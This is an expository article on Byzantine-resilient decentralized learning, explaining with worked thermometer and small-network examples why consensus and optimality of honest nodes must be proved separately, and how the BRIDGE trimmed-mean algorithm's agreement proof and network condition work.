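# Consensus and optimality in decentralized learning with adversarial participants: what has to be proved separately

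## Learning over a network with faulty participants

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many machines, with no central server to coordinate them. Each machine keeps its own data and its own copy of the model, and exchanges messages only with the machines it has a direct link to. Engineers use this approach when the data are too private or too large to gather in one place, or when they come from sensors, self-driving cars or robot swarms that have no natural centre. Some machines may break down or be taken over by an attacker, and then send false messages to the others. The theory of Byzantine-resilient learning deals with what the machines that still work correctly can learn in that case, and how to prove it.

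### The learning problem

A model is a list of d numbers, written w. A loss function f(w, z) measures how badly the model w does on a data sample z, and the samples come from some probability distribution. The statistical risk of w is its expected loss on a fresh sample:

F(w) = E[f(w, z)]

The statistical risk minimiser, w*, is the model for which F is lowest. Nobody can compute F, because nobody knows the distribution. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n samples actually held:

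F̂(w) = (1/n) · [f(w, z₁) + … + f(w, zₙ)]

Suppose each sample is a thermometer reading z and the model is a single number w, with loss ½(w − z)². The statistical risk is then lowest at the true mean temperature, and the empirical risk is lowest at the average of the readings. With n independent readings, that average typically misses the true mean by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one reading.

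Other losses need one more step. For any fixed w, the average loss F̂(w) approaches the expected loss F(w) as n grows, by the law of large numbers. But the minimiser of F̂ depends on the samples, so F̂ and F must be close at every w in the relevant region at once. If they are, and F has a single minimiser, then the minimiser of F̂ must lie near it. *ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) gives the usual rate for independent samples as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

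Most proofs in this field assume that the loss is strongly convex. A function is λ-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least λ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact, which gives it exactly one minimum. The losses of ridge regression and regularised logistic regression are strongly convex, but those of deep neural networks are not.

An algorithm that runs for a finite time on finite data misses w* for two reasons. It has not yet reached the bottom of the empirical risk (algorithmic error), and the bottom of the empirical risk is not the bottom of the statistical risk (statistical error). Fang, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *RESIST*, accordingly treat algorithmic convergence and statistical convergence as two rates, each needing its own analysis. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized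 Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, make a similar division in terms of loss. Write ŵ for the algorithm's output and w_emp for the empirical minimiser. Then, in expectation,

F(ŵ) − F(w*) = [F(ŵ) − F̂(ŵ)] + [F̂(ŵ) − F̂(w_emp)] + [F̂(w_emp) − F(w*)]

The first bracket is the generalization error, the gap between performance on new data and on the training data. The second is the optimization error. The third is at most zero in expectation, because F̂(w_emp) is at most F̂(w*), and the expectation of F̂(w*) is F(w*). Bounding the first two therefore bounds the whole sum in expectation.

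### Many nodes and no server

Now spread the data over a network of M machines, or nodes, each with N samples, so that the network holds MN in all. Write N_j for the set of neighbours of node j, the nodes that can send it messages, and |N_j| for their number (N without a subscript is always the sample count). Node j has its own empirical risk f_j, the average loss on its N samples, and its own model w_j. The nodes' joint task is to

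minimise (1/M) · [f₁(w₁) + … + f_M(w_M)], subject to w_i = w_j for all i and j.

Without the constraint, each node would fit only its own data. Nodes cooperate to get a more accurate estimate than they could alone. In the thermometer example, a node with 100 readings would miss the true temperature by about σ/10, while twenty such nodes working together would miss it by about σ/45.

The standard method is decentralized gradient descent. At each iteration t, node j takes a weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models, and then a step downhill on its own empirical risk:

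w_j(t+1) = Σ a_ji w_i(t) − ρ(t) ∇f_j(w_j(t)), where the sum runs over j and its neighbours i.

The weights a_ji are non-negative and, for each j, sum to one. The gradient ∇f_j points in the direction of f_j's fastest increase, and the step size ρ(t) sets how far the node moves against it. Averaging brings the models closer together, but the gradient steps move them apart again because each node has different samples and so a slightly different downhill direction.

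The step sizes ρ(t) are usually required to be non-increasing and tend to zero, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the models move as far as they need to from a bad starting point, while the shrinking steps weaken each node's local updates until averaging dominates. A common choice is ρ(t) = 1/(λ(t₀ + t)), where λ is the strong-convexity constant and t₀ is a fixed offset.

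With no faults this works, by a classical result that Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) restate in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* for models consisting of a single number. If the network is strongly connected (messages can travel from any node to any other), the losses are convex with bounded gradients, and the weights are doubly stochastic, then every node's model converges to the same minimiser of the average loss. Doubly stochastic means that the weights each node applies sum to one, and so do the weights applied to each node's model, which makes every node's data count equally in the final model.

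Learning through a trusted server is simpler in one respect. As Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, describe it, the server stores the only copy of the model and sends it to all nodes. The nodes return gradients, and the server combines them and updates the model. Faulty nodes can still corrupt the result, so the server has to filter the gradients it receives, but there is one model and agreement comes free. In a decentralized network each node filters what it happens to receive, and two honest nodes with different neighbours can keep different messages and compute different averages. Agreement then needs a proof. (Terminology varies: many papers write "distributed" for both settings, and the full title of *ByRDiE* uses both words for the setting without a server.)

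### Byzantine nodes

Byzantine faults, the worst kind, take their name from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals of a Byzantine army must agree by messenger on whether to attack a city while some of them are traitors. In decentralized learning, a node is Byzantine if, at any iteration, it updates its model by a rule other than the prescribed one or sends its neighbours anything other than the prescribed message. The definition covers broken hardware as well as deliberate attacks, and is much broader than a crash, after which a node only stops sending messages.

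A Byzantine node can also send different false values to different neighbours at the same time. Sundaram and Gharesifard use "malicious" only for the weaker adversary that must send all its neighbours the same value, as a radio transmitter does. They also assume that the attacker knows the whole network and every node's loss function before choosing which nodes to corrupt, and that the corrupted nodes can coordinate.

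The remaining r nodes, which follow the protocol, are called honest. The algorithms take as input a number b, an assumed maximum number of Byzantine nodes, so r is at least M − b. Nobody needs to know the true count, and Yang and colleagues describe b as typically "a crude upper bound". Setting b too high makes nodes discard more honest messages than they need to.

A single such node can control the outcome of ordinary gradient descent. Suppose it keeps sending the same fixed value and ignores everything it receives. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if its messages can reach every other node, directly or through intermediaries, and the step sizes tend to zero, then all honest nodes converge to that value. Averaging keeps pulling the honest nodes towards the fixed value, while the shrinking step sizes weaken the effect of the gradients that might pull them back towards the data. Two Byzantine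 nodes that send different fixed values can prevent the honest nodes from agreeing.

Adversarial nodes cannot always be identified. A node that follows the protocol but uses an invented loss function looks exactly like an honest node with unusual data. Algorithms of the kind analysed here therefore limit the influence of each message without trying to identify the adversarial nodes.

### The BRIDGE algorithm

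BRIDGE, short for Byzantine-resilient decentralized gradient descent, adds one filtering step to the ordinary method. *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019) introduced it for strongly convex losses, and a later version of the paper (Fang, Yang and Bajwa, 2022) extended the analysis to some non-convex losses. Each honest node j starts from an initial model w_j(0) and repeats the following at every iteration t.

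1. Broadcast w_j(t) to the nodes that can hear it.
2. Receive a model w_i(t) from every neighbour i. A Byzantine neighbour may have put anything in its place.
3. For each coordinate k from 1 to d, sort the received values of that coordinate, then discard the b largest and the b smallest.
4. Average the surviving values together with the node's own. This gives the k-th entry of a filtered vector y_j(t):

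   [y_j(t)]_k = (1 / (|N_j| − 2b + 1)) · (the node's own k-th value + the sum of the surviving k-th values)

5. Take a gradient step from the filtered vector: w_j(t+1) = y_j(t) − ρ(t) ∇f_j(w_j(t)).

Steps 3 and 4 compute the trimmed mean. Each node averages its own value, which is never filtered, with the |N_j| − 2b neighbour values that remain after 2b are discarded, so the divisor is |N_j| − 2b + 1. Each node needs at least 2b + 1 neighbours for any outside value to survive. That is enough to run the rule, but the proof of agreement also needs a condition on the network as a whole.

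Suppose b = 1 and a node whose own value in some coordinate is 2.1 receives 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 and 500 from its five neighbours. A plain average of the six numbers is about 85. The trimmed mean drops 500 and 1.9 and averages the other four, which gives 2.15. If the faulty neighbour sends 2.25 instead of 500, the trimmed mean drops 1.9 and 2.3, keeps the false value, and gives about 2.14. The proof of agreement relies on the fact that this false value lies between two values that honest neighbours sent.

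Several details of the rule matter for the proofs. The nodes exchange models, not gradients, so the filter acts on models, whereas a server would filter gradients. Node j computes its gradient at its own model w_j(t), not at the filtered vector y_j(t). The filter treats each coordinate separately, so it may keep the third entry of a neighbour's model and discard the fourth. As a result, y_j(t) need not be a weighted average of the whole models that nodes sent.

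When b = 0, the filter discards nothing and BRIDGE reduces to ordinary decentralized gradient descent. BRIDGE also never permanently marks a neighbour as faulty, so a node that misbehaves for a while and then recovers can contribute again.

The later version presents BRIDGE as a framework that also accepts other filters, including the coordinate-wise median and Krum, which selects the neighbour's model that is closest to the models nearest it. Fang and colleagues prove convergence only for the trimmed-mean variant, which they call BRIDGE-T. The earlier algorithm, ByRDiE, uses the same trimmed mean but updates one coordinate of the model at a time across the whole network, which is slow when d is large.

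### The two goals

*ByRDiE* contains an explicit statement of what such an algorithm has to achieve, and Yang and Bajwa repeat it for BRIDGE almost word for word. In common notation:

- **Consensus.** For any two honest nodes i and j, the difference between w_i(t) and w_j(t) tends to zero as the number of iterations t grows.
- **Optimality.** For every honest node j, the model w_j approaches w* as the number of samples per node, N, grows.

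The second goal as written mentions only samples, but it also depends on iterations. Yang and Bajwa add in *ByRDiE* that it requires understanding both the statistical and the algorithmic convergence of the method. The 2019 *BRIDGE* paper proves that the honest nodes' models converge to w* with probability approaching one as N grows. Consensus is not defined in terms of probability or w*, so honest nodes satisfy it even if they have all converged to an attacker's fixed value.

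Neither goal refers to the minimiser of the empirical risk, which ordinary decentralized gradient descent finds. Both papers cite an earlier result that once b is 1 or more, no algorithm can guarantee finding the natural substitute, the exact minimiser of the average of f_j over the honest nodes. The algorithm also does not know which nodes are honest. Yang and Bajwa aim at w* instead, and for that they need every node's samples to come independently from the same distribution.

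## Why agreement and optimality are separate claims

Honest nodes can agree without learning anything, and each can learn w* without exchanging messages. The thermometer example shows both. A sample is again a reading z, the loss is ½(w − z)², and w* is the true mean temperature, here 20 degrees. The readings have variance 1, and each node holds N = 100 of them. If m_j is the average of node j's readings, then node j's empirical risk has gradient w − m_j at w and is minimized at m_j.

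### Three small examples

Suppose an algorithm makes every honest node output 0, regardless of its readings. The honest models are equal at every iteration and no Byzantine node can disturb them, so the algorithm achieves consensus. But its output is 20 degrees wrong, and collecting more readings does not reduce the error. Work on Byzantine agreement rules out such solutions with a second condition, which Su (2021) lists as validity in *Resilient distributed machine learning* and which requires the outputs to lie within the range of the honest nodes' inputs. Validity limits the error, but as Su points out, the agreed value can still be biased, and the honest nodes do not control the size of the bias.

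Ordinary decentralized gradient descent can also end in agreement on a wrong value, and there an attacker picks the value. Take three honest nodes and one Byzantine node, all of which hear each other, and let each honest node give weight ¼ to every value, its own included. The Byzantine node always sends c = 50. Write w(t) for the average of the three honest models and m for the average of their readings. One iteration gives

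w(t+1) = ¾ w(t) + ¼ c − ρ(w(t) − m).

If the step size ρ stayed fixed, w would settle where the pull towards c balances the pull towards the data, at

w = (c + 4ρm) / (1 + 4ρ).

With m = 20, w is 41.4 for ρ = 0.1, 48.8 for ρ = 0.01 and 49.9 for ρ = 0.001. As the step size tends to zero, w tends to 50, in line with the general result of Sundaram and Gharesifard on a node that repeats one value. More readings do not help, because they only make m more accurate, and the weight of m tends to zero. The three honest nodes still agree, because they all compute the same average and their models differ only by their latest gradient steps, which also tend to zero.

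A server would make agreement automatic, but it would not prevent this kind of failure. Yang and colleagues describe the corresponding attack on a server that averages gradients from M nodes. If the honest gradients sum to g, a Byzantine node that sends Mg′ − g can make the server's average equal any g′ it chooses. With many nodes, that message has to be very large, which makes it easier to detect. The attacker in the decentralized network doesn't need an extreme value, because the honest nodes settle on a false value of 21 degrees just as surely as on one of 50.

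In the third example, every node ignores its neighbours and trains alone, so Byzantine nodes have no influence. Node j ends at m_j, which typically misses the true temperature by 0.1. As N grows, every honest node approaches w*, so the optimality goal holds as Yang and Bajwa wrote it. Consensus fails because two honest nodes with 100 readings each typically differ by about 0.14 (√2 times 0.1), and further iterations will not bring them closer.

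### Agreement at fixed N, and the order of the limits

The third example is less clear-cut than the other two, because the disagreement of 0.14 also disappears as N grows. It has to. By the triangle inequality,

‖w_i − w_j‖ ≤ ‖w_i − w*‖ + ‖w_j − w*‖,

so if every honest node approaches w*, any two of them approach each other. Once both the iterations and the samples tend to infinity, optimality at every node implies agreement, while the first two examples show that agreement does not imply optimality.

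A consensus theorem is still worth proving because real nodes have finitely many samples. It guarantees that the honest nodes end up with the same model on the data they actually hold, which training separately does not. Pooling data would also improve accuracy, with nine honest nodes erring by about 0.033 together, against 0.1 for each alone. An optimality result that covers only the limit of infinite data does not distinguish pooling from training separately, since both errors go to zero.

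Agreement and optimality together do not guarantee that gain either. If all nine honest nodes adopted m₁, node 1's average, they would agree at every N and approach w* as N grew, but they would still err by 0.1. A better rate than training alone therefore has to be proved separately, and it depends on how many nodes' data enter the common model.

The two limits do different work, and training alone shows this in one line. With the step size ρ(t) = 1/(t + 2), a node that starts at w_j(0) has after t iterations an error of exactly

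w_j(t) − w* = (m_j − w*) + (w_j(0) − m_j) / (t + 1).

The first term is statistical error and the second is algorithmic error. For a node that starts at 0, the algorithmic error is about 0.2 degrees after 99 iterations and 0.02 degrees after 999. By then the statistical error, about 0.1 degrees, dominates. If N tends to infinity while t stays fixed, only the second term remains, and all nodes that started at the same point agree on a wrong value. If t tends to infinity while N stays fixed, only the first term remains, and it differs from node to node.

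The full guarantee for an algorithm such as ByRDiE or BRIDGE has three parts, and each must hold whatever the Byzantine nodes do.

1. Agreement. For every fixed N, the difference between any two honest models tends to zero as t grows. This holds for every data set, with no probability attached, and w* plays no part in it.
2. Algorithmic convergence. For a fixed N and a tolerance ε that is not too small for that N, enough iterations bring every honest node's statistical risk within ε of the minimum, with high probability over the draw of the samples.
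3. Statistical convergence. The tolerance that the nodes can reach shrinks to zero as N grows, and the proof has to establish how fast.

Together, the second and third parts imply that for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there is a number N₀ such that, for every N ≥ N₀, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk F(w_j(t)) − F(w*) of every honest node eventually stays below ε. Yang and Bajwa's convergence theorem for ByRDiE has this form, with the iteration limit inside the probability. They also obtain an algorithmic rate of order 1/ε passes over the coordinates, if the algorithm solves each one-coordinate problem to the end.

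Agreement and optimality also need different assumptions. Yang and Bajwa's agreement theorem for ByRDiE requires a condition on the network and a bound on how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Its proof does not require the nodes' data to come from the same distribution, but the convergence theorem relies on that assumption throughout.

The 2019 *BRIDGE* paper compares rates using the error in a node's direction of descent, which in the thermometer example is the error of the average reading. This error is of order 1/√N for a node on its own and 1/√(MN) for a network without faults. BRIDGE's error is of order 1/√N_eff, where the effective sample size N_eff is N divided by the sum of the squared weights of the honest nodes. N_eff is rN if all r honest nodes have equal weight and N if one node has all the weight, so BRIDGE's error falls between the other two.

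### Why no algorithm finds the exact empirical optimum

The average risk over all M nodes is not a usable target because the honest nodes may never learn anything about the faulty nodes' losses, as *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) explains. Su and Vaidya (2015) proved in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* that with even one Byzantine node, no algorithm can guarantee finding the minimum of the honest nodes' average risk either.

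Four nodes are enough to see why. Let their empirical risks (the optimization literature calls them costs) be quadratics ½(w − m_j)² with minima at 0, 0, 1 and 1, and compare two situations:

- Node 4 is faulty. The honest minima are 0, 0 and 1, and the honest average has its minimum at 1/3.
- Node 1 is faulty. The honest minima are 0, 1 and 1, and the honest average has its minimum at 2/3.

In both situations, the faulty node follows the protocol exactly but uses the made-up cost just given, so every message is the same. Nodes 2 and 3 are honest in both situations and must give the same output in each, because they cannot tell the two apart from the messages they receive. The correct answer is 1/3 in one situation and 2/3 in the other, which means their output is wrong by at least 1/6 in at least one of them.

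The argument places no limit on communication or computing power. The nodes could send each other complete descriptions of their costs and be no better off. The argument does not use agreement either, because nodes 2 and 3 each fail individually. Four nodes is the smallest network in which the question arises for one fault, because Su and Vaidya require all honest nodes to output the same value, which brings in the condition M > 3b from classical Byzantine agreement. Su notes that with heterogeneous data, the honest nodes cannot find out who is faulty.

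### What remains possible for scalar models

Su and Vaidya therefore weaken the goal to minimizing a weighted average of the honest costs, Σ α_j f_j, where the weights α_j are non-negative and sum to one but need not be equal. Ideally each weight would be 1/r. The question is then how many honest nodes can have non-negligible weight.

For models consisting of a single number, the minimum of any weighted average of honest costs lies between the smallest and the largest honest minimum. With the four minima moved to −1, 0, 0 and 1, the output must therefore lie between −1 and 0 if node 4 is faulty, and between 0 and 1 if node 1 is faulty. Nodes 2 and 3 cannot tell which of the two is faulty, so they must output 0. If it is node 4, the equally weighted optimum is −1/3, and 0 is optimal only if node 1, which is honest, has weight zero. Su and Vaidya generalize this argument to show that no algorithm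 can guarantee non-zero weight to more than r − b of the r honest nodes.

They also show that r − b is achievable. In their simplest algorithm, every node sends its complete cost function to all the others, using a broadcast protocol that ensures all honest nodes receive the same version even from a faulty sender. Each node then removes the b largest positive and b most negative derivatives of the costs and finds the point where the rest sum to zero. For the minima 0, 0, 1 and 1 and a point w between 0 and 1, the derivatives are w, w, w − 1 and w − 1. Removing one of each sign leaves a sum of 2w − 1, so the output is ½. If node 4 is faulty, this is the optimum when the three honest nodes have weights ¼, ¼ and ½, whereas equal treatment would give each ⅓. In general, at least r − b honest nodes receive weights of at least 1/(2(r − b)) if M exceeds 3b.

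Sending whole functions requires a lot of communication. Su describes a later algorithm, also by Su and Vaidya, that achieves the same weights with less. At each iteration, every node sends only its current model and derivative, then trims the lists of models and derivatives it receives. The guaranteed weight is at least half the largest conceivable weight, 1/(r − b). The proof first shows that the honest nodes' models converge to each other, then that they approach the set of all minima permitted by those weights, so "optimality" here means approaching this set. The result has two serious limitations for machine learning. The guaranteed weights get much worse as the model dimension d grows, and they may not be the best possible on networks where some pairs of nodes have no direct link.

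Sundaram and Gharesifard treat such incomplete networks, again for scalar models. Their filter differs slightly from the trimmed mean in BRIDGE because a node discards up to b values above its own and up to b below it. They prove that if the network is sufficiently well connected and the step sizes tend to zero but sum to infinity, the honest nodes agree, and their common value ends up between the smallest and largest of the honest nodes' individual minimizers, whatever the adversary does.

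The optimality proof uses agreement. No honest node accepts a value above the highest honest model, so averaging cannot raise that maximum. Suppose the honest nodes nearly agree on a point above all their own minima. Every honest derivative is then positive, so every gradient step moves down, and because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the models eventually return to the interval. Without near-agreement, one node's model could be far above the interval while others remained below the largest minimum, and the gradients would not all point the same way. The same argument works from below.

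But the common value need not settle in that interval. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example with five nodes that all hear each other. Three honest nodes have the cost w², the fourth has (w − 9)², and the fifth is malicious. The malicious node first copies the three, which then discard the fourth node's value as too extreme, so all the honest nodes drift towards 0. Once they are close to 0, the malicious node switches to a value above the fourth node's. The filter then removes the malicious value and keeps the fourth node's, so the honest nodes drift towards a compromise between 0 and 9. The malicious node then goes back to copying and repeats the cycle forever. The honest nodes reach consensus, because their differences tend to zero, but the value they share keeps moving back and forth. This happens even with step sizes that satisfy the usual conditions, including a finite sum of squares.

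### The price of resilience

Sundaram and Gharesifard show that, for general convex costs, if an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when there are no adversaries, then a single adversary can drive all nodes to any value it chooses without being detected. No algorithm can therefore guarantee both the exact optimum when there is no attack and only mild degradation when there is one.

Suppose three honest thermometers average 20 degrees and an attacker controlling a fourth wants the algorithm to return 50. The attacker can follow the protocol with a cost whose minimum is at 140, because (3 · 20 + 140)/4 = 50. An algorithm that is exact without attack has to return 50, since the fourth node could be honest and really have that cost. The theorem allows a minimum at 140 because it assumes that costs are convex with bounded gradients "but otherwise completely arbitrary", whereas someone who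 knew that the four thermometers hung in the same room would reject that value.

A resilient algorithm can miss the optimum even when every node is honest. Suppose four honest nodes have minima at 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the optimum is ¼. If the fourth node were faulty but sent the same messages, all honest minima would be at 0, and an algorithm guaranteed to stay within the honest interval would have to output 0. The algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, so it also outputs 0 when all four nodes are honest and misses the optimum by ¼. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes a loss in optimality as a consequence of making distributed optimization resilient.

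The size of the loss depends on the network. If all M nodes are linked to each other and b = 1, the same argument gives a loss of 1/M, which is negligible in a large network. Sundaram and Gharesifard also consider a stronger adversary, limited only in how many neighbours of each honest node it corrupts. Their example has a core of 3K nodes, all linked to each other, and K outer nodes, each linked to three core nodes of its own. Every core node has only one outer neighbour, so an adversary limited to one neighbour per honest node may corrupt all the outer nodes. If the outer nodes have their minima at 1 and the core nodes at 0, a resilient algorithm must ignore the outer nodes even when they are honest, and the loss is again ¼, however large K is.

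### Why identically distributed data rescue the statistical goal

All these losses occur because the honest nodes' costs have different minima. Sundaram and Gharesifard note that if every cost has the same minimum, each node can find it alone, regardless of the number of adversaries. Honest nodes are close to this case when they draw independent samples from a common distribution, because their empirical risks then differ only by sampling error and all approach the same statistical risk F as N grows.

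The impossibility result holds at every finite N, but its effect shrinks as N grows if honest nodes draw from the same distribution. In the four-node example, the distance between the two candidate optima is a third of the distance between the two groups of minima. When the minima are 0 and 1, the candidates are 1/3 apart, and more data do not change this. When the minima are averages of 100 readings from the same distribution, two of them typically differ by 0.14, and the candidates are about 0.05 apart. With 10,000 readings per node, the candidates are about 0.005 apart. The honest nodes still cannot tell which candidate is the true honest optimum, but both candidates approach w*. If honest nodes draw from different distributions, the gap does not close, and some error remains however much data they collect.

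For scalar models, the interval guarantee then becomes a guarantee about w*. Any weighted average of the honest averages m_j lies between the smallest and largest of them, even if the attacker chooses the weights after seeing all the data. With nine honest nodes and 100 readings each, the least accurate of the nine averages is typically off from the true temperature by about 0.18, and with 10,000 readings each by about 0.018. As the number of readings grows, the whole interval shrinks to w*, and the endless oscillation in the five-node example shrinks with it.

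Nodes' costs can be related without being identical. In the second part of their report, Su and Vaidya let each node's cost be a convex combination of k input functions, so different nodes hold overlapping information about the same functions.

The interval argument is too weak for machine learning. It gives no benefit from cooperation, because 0.18 is worse than the 0.1 that a node typically achieves alone. The attacker may concentrate the weight on a few unlucky nodes, and the interval guarantee does not limit this. The argument also applies only to single numbers. A filter that treats each coordinate separately can give a node a large weight in one coordinate and none in the next, so the result need not minimise any single weighted average of the honest risks. Yang and Bajwa note more generally that scalar results alone do not guarantee that a vector algorithm built on the same ideas reaches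 the minimum of either the empirical or the statistical risk.

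## Proving that honest nodes agree

The agreement proof for BRIDGE works on one coordinate of the model at a time, so most of the proof treats a model as a single number. False values that survive the trimming could keep the honest nodes from agreeing, and so could gradient steps that pull each node towards its own data. The proof first handles the false values by rewriting every filtered average using only honest values.

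### Replacing a false value with honest ones

In an example network of five nodes with b = 1, every node receives values from all the others. Nodes A, B, C and D are honest and hold the values 2, 4, 5 and 9. The fifth node is Byzantine and sends B the value 6. B therefore receives 2, 5, 9 and 6, discards the 2 and the 9, and averages the other two with its own 4 to get a new value of 5.

The false 6 has a weight of 1/3 in this average. But 6 lies between the discarded values 2 and 9, which both came from honest nodes, and it equals 3/7 · 2 + 4/7 · 9. Substituting this for the 6 gives

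5 = 1/3 · 4 + 1/7 · 2 + 1/3 · 5 + 4/21 · 9.

The four weights are non-negative and sum to one, and every value on the right belongs to an honest node. B therefore ends up with the same value it would have if there were no Byzantine node and it had averaged the honest values with these weights.

If the Byzantine node sends 1000 instead, B discards the 2 and the 1000 and averages 4, 5 and 9, which gives 6. The false value still affects the result, because B discards it instead of the 9. The honest weights are now 1/3 each for B, C and D, and zero for A. Whatever the fifth node sends, B's new value lies between 11/3 and 6, well inside the honest range from 2 to 9.

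The replacement works for any b. If a node keeps a false value, it discards at most b − 1 other false values, so the b smallest values it discards include at least one honest value, and so do the b largest. Every false value it keeps therefore lies between two discarded honest values and equals some weighted average of them.

### The update in matrix form

Write Ω(t) for the column of the r honest nodes' values at iteration t, in one coordinate, and g(t) for the column of their gradients in that coordinate. After the replacement, the BRIDGE update at all honest nodes reads

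Ω(t+1) = Y(t) Ω(t) − ρ(t) g(t).

Row j of the matrix Y(t) lists the weights that node j in effect gives to the honest values. If the Byzantine node sends 6 to everyone, the five-node example has this matrix:

| New value at | Weight on A (2) | Weight on B (4) | Weight on C (5) | Weight on D (9) | Result before the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 2/15 | 4.33 |
| B | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/21 | 5 |
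| C | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/21 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 |

Each row of Y(t) sums to one, so the matrix is row-stochastic, and without gradient steps every honest value would stay within the range of the previous honest values. The columns do not sum to one (column A sums to about 0.62 and column C to about 1.33), so some nodes influence the outcome more than others. This imbalance affects the accuracy of the final model but not whether the honest nodes agree.

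Y(t) depends on the honest values, the false values and the coordinate, so the equation is not linear despite its form. No node could compute Y(t), because the replacement weights depend on which values are false. The nodes run the trimmed mean, and the matrix appears only in the proof. As Yang and Bajwa point out for ByRDiE, the matrix is not unique, since one can usually write a false value as an average of honest ones in more than one way, and the proof does not require anyone to know it.

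However, a row-stochastic matrix does not have to bring values together: the identity matrix is row-stochastic but leaves every difference unchanged. The proof needs a Y(t) that gives substantial weight to enough honest neighbours, and the freedom to choose among several matrices makes this possible. Vaidya (2012), in *Matrix Representation of Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, used that freedom to "design" the matrix for a method with the same filter as BRIDGE but no gradient steps.

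The need for a design shows up when b is larger than the real number of Byzantine nodes. Suppose the fifth node in the example is honest after all and really holds 6. B still discards the 2 and the 9 and gets 5. The obvious weights are now 1/3 each for B, C and the fifth node, and zero for both A and D, so two honest neighbours have no weight although b is only 1. Vaidya's construction leaves each surviving neighbour half of its weight and rewrites the other half as an average of discarded honest values. Here that gives B's own value a weight of 1/3 and each of the four neighbours 1/6, and the result is the same:

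1/3 · 4 + 1/6 · (2 + 5 + 6 + 9) = 5.

Vaidya proves that, in general, the matrix can be chosen so that in each row at most b honest neighbours have a weight below a fixed positive number β. The number β depends on b and the network, but not on the iteration or what the Byzantine nodes do.

The 2019 version of *BRIDGE* uses the simple weights, and Fang and colleagues switch to halved ones in the revision. As printed, their formula omits the factor of ½ that Vaidya's formula includes for the half that goes to discarded neighbours, so the rows sum to more than one.

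### The network condition

In any iteration, each honest node may in effect ignore up to b of its honest neighbours, and the attacker can influence which ones. To cover every case, the proof considers every graph that can result from removing the Byzantine nodes and all their links, and then b more incoming links at each remaining node. Each of these is called a reduced graph. Vaidya shows that whatever happens in an iteration, there is a reduced graph whose links all have a weight of at least β in Y(t).

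BRIDGE requires every reduced graph to contain a source component of at least b + 1 nodes. A source component is a set of nodes that each have directed paths to every other node in the graph. Some group of honest nodes must therefore still be able to influence all the others, even after the worst possible loss of links. Nodes outside the source component need not influence the nodes inside it.

Honest nodes can fail to agree if a reduced graph has no source component. In one example, eight honest nodes form two groups of four, with b = 1, and each node receives values from the other three members of its group and one partner in the other group. The first group holds the value 0 and the second holds 1. A node in the first group receives 0, 0, 0 and 1, discards the 1 and one of the zeros, and stays at 0. A node in the second group stays at 1 for the same reason, so the two groups never agree.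 With gradient steps, each group would train on its own data, and its members would discard their partners' values as long as the two groups' ranges did not overlap. The corresponding reduced graph lacks all the links between partners, so it consists of two separate groups and has no source component.

Now add a ninth node, which is Byzantine and has links to all eight others. It can send 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. The members of the first group then receive four zeros and a 1, and again discard the 1. Each honest node has two links that might have connected it to the other group, but the attacker corrupted one and the filter removed the other. This is why a reduced graph lacks both the Byzantine nodes and b further links at each honest node.

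Such a split can happen even when every node has enough neighbours to run BRIDGE. BRIDGE needs 2b + 1 neighbours per node, which is three here, and each of the eight nodes in the first example has four. Fang and colleagues observed that random networks in which every node has more than 2b neighbours often satisfy the condition, but this does not guarantee that a given network will.

The minimum size of b + 1 adds nothing to the condition. Su and Vaidya (2018), in *Fault-Tolerant Distributed Optimization (Part IV)*, report that if every reduced graph has a source component, that component has at least b + 1 nodes. No link can lead into a source component from outside, because the node at the other end would then belong to it too. If the component had b nodes or fewer, one could choose the removed links differently and remove every link that leads out of it, since each outside node would lose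 at most b incoming links. Neither part could then reach the other, so this new reduced graph would have no source component.

The condition is also necessary. In *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012), Vaidya, Tseng and Liang proved a necessary and sufficient condition on the network for iterative algorithms of this kind to reach Byzantine consensus. Su and Vaidya state it in the form used here, that consensus is possible if and only if every reduced graph has a source component. A better filter of the same local kind would therefore not work on a network that fails the condition. Yang and Bajwa acknowledge that the condition is stringent, since it guards against the case in which all the Byzantine nodes surround a single honest one, but they consider such conditions unavoidable for algorithms that filter locally.

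### Checking the condition

The condition is easy to verify for fully connected networks. In the five-node example, each honest node has three honest neighbours and loses one of those links. If a group of honest nodes has no incoming links from outside, at most one honest node can be outside it, so the group has at least three members. Two separate groups like this would need six honest nodes, and there are only four. All influence must therefore start from a single group, the source component. The same argument works for any fully connected network with M > 3b.

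For other networks, one can in principle check every reduced graph, since there are finitely many, but their number grows extremely fast. The five-node network has 3⁴ = 81 of them, because each of the four honest nodes loses one of three links. With 49 honest nodes that each have 24 honest neighbours, and b still equal to 1, there are 24⁴⁹, or about 4 · 10⁶⁷. Since nobody knows which nodes are Byzantine, one has to repeat the check for every set of nodes that might be. In *ByRDiE*, Yang and Bajwa called efficient certification an open problem, and Fang and colleagues still did in the revised *BRIDGE* paper.

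The closest results concern a related property, r-robustness, where r is a threshold, not the number of honest nodes. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate non-empty groups of nodes, at least one group has a member with r or more incoming links from outside that group. A (2b + 1)-robust network satisfies BRIDGE's condition. If some reduced graph had no source component, it would contain two separate groups with no incoming links. But in the full network, a member of one of these groups has at least 2b + 1 incoming links from outside it. At most b of them come from Byzantine nodes and at most b more are removed to form the reduced graph, so at least one remains, which contradicts the group having no incoming links.

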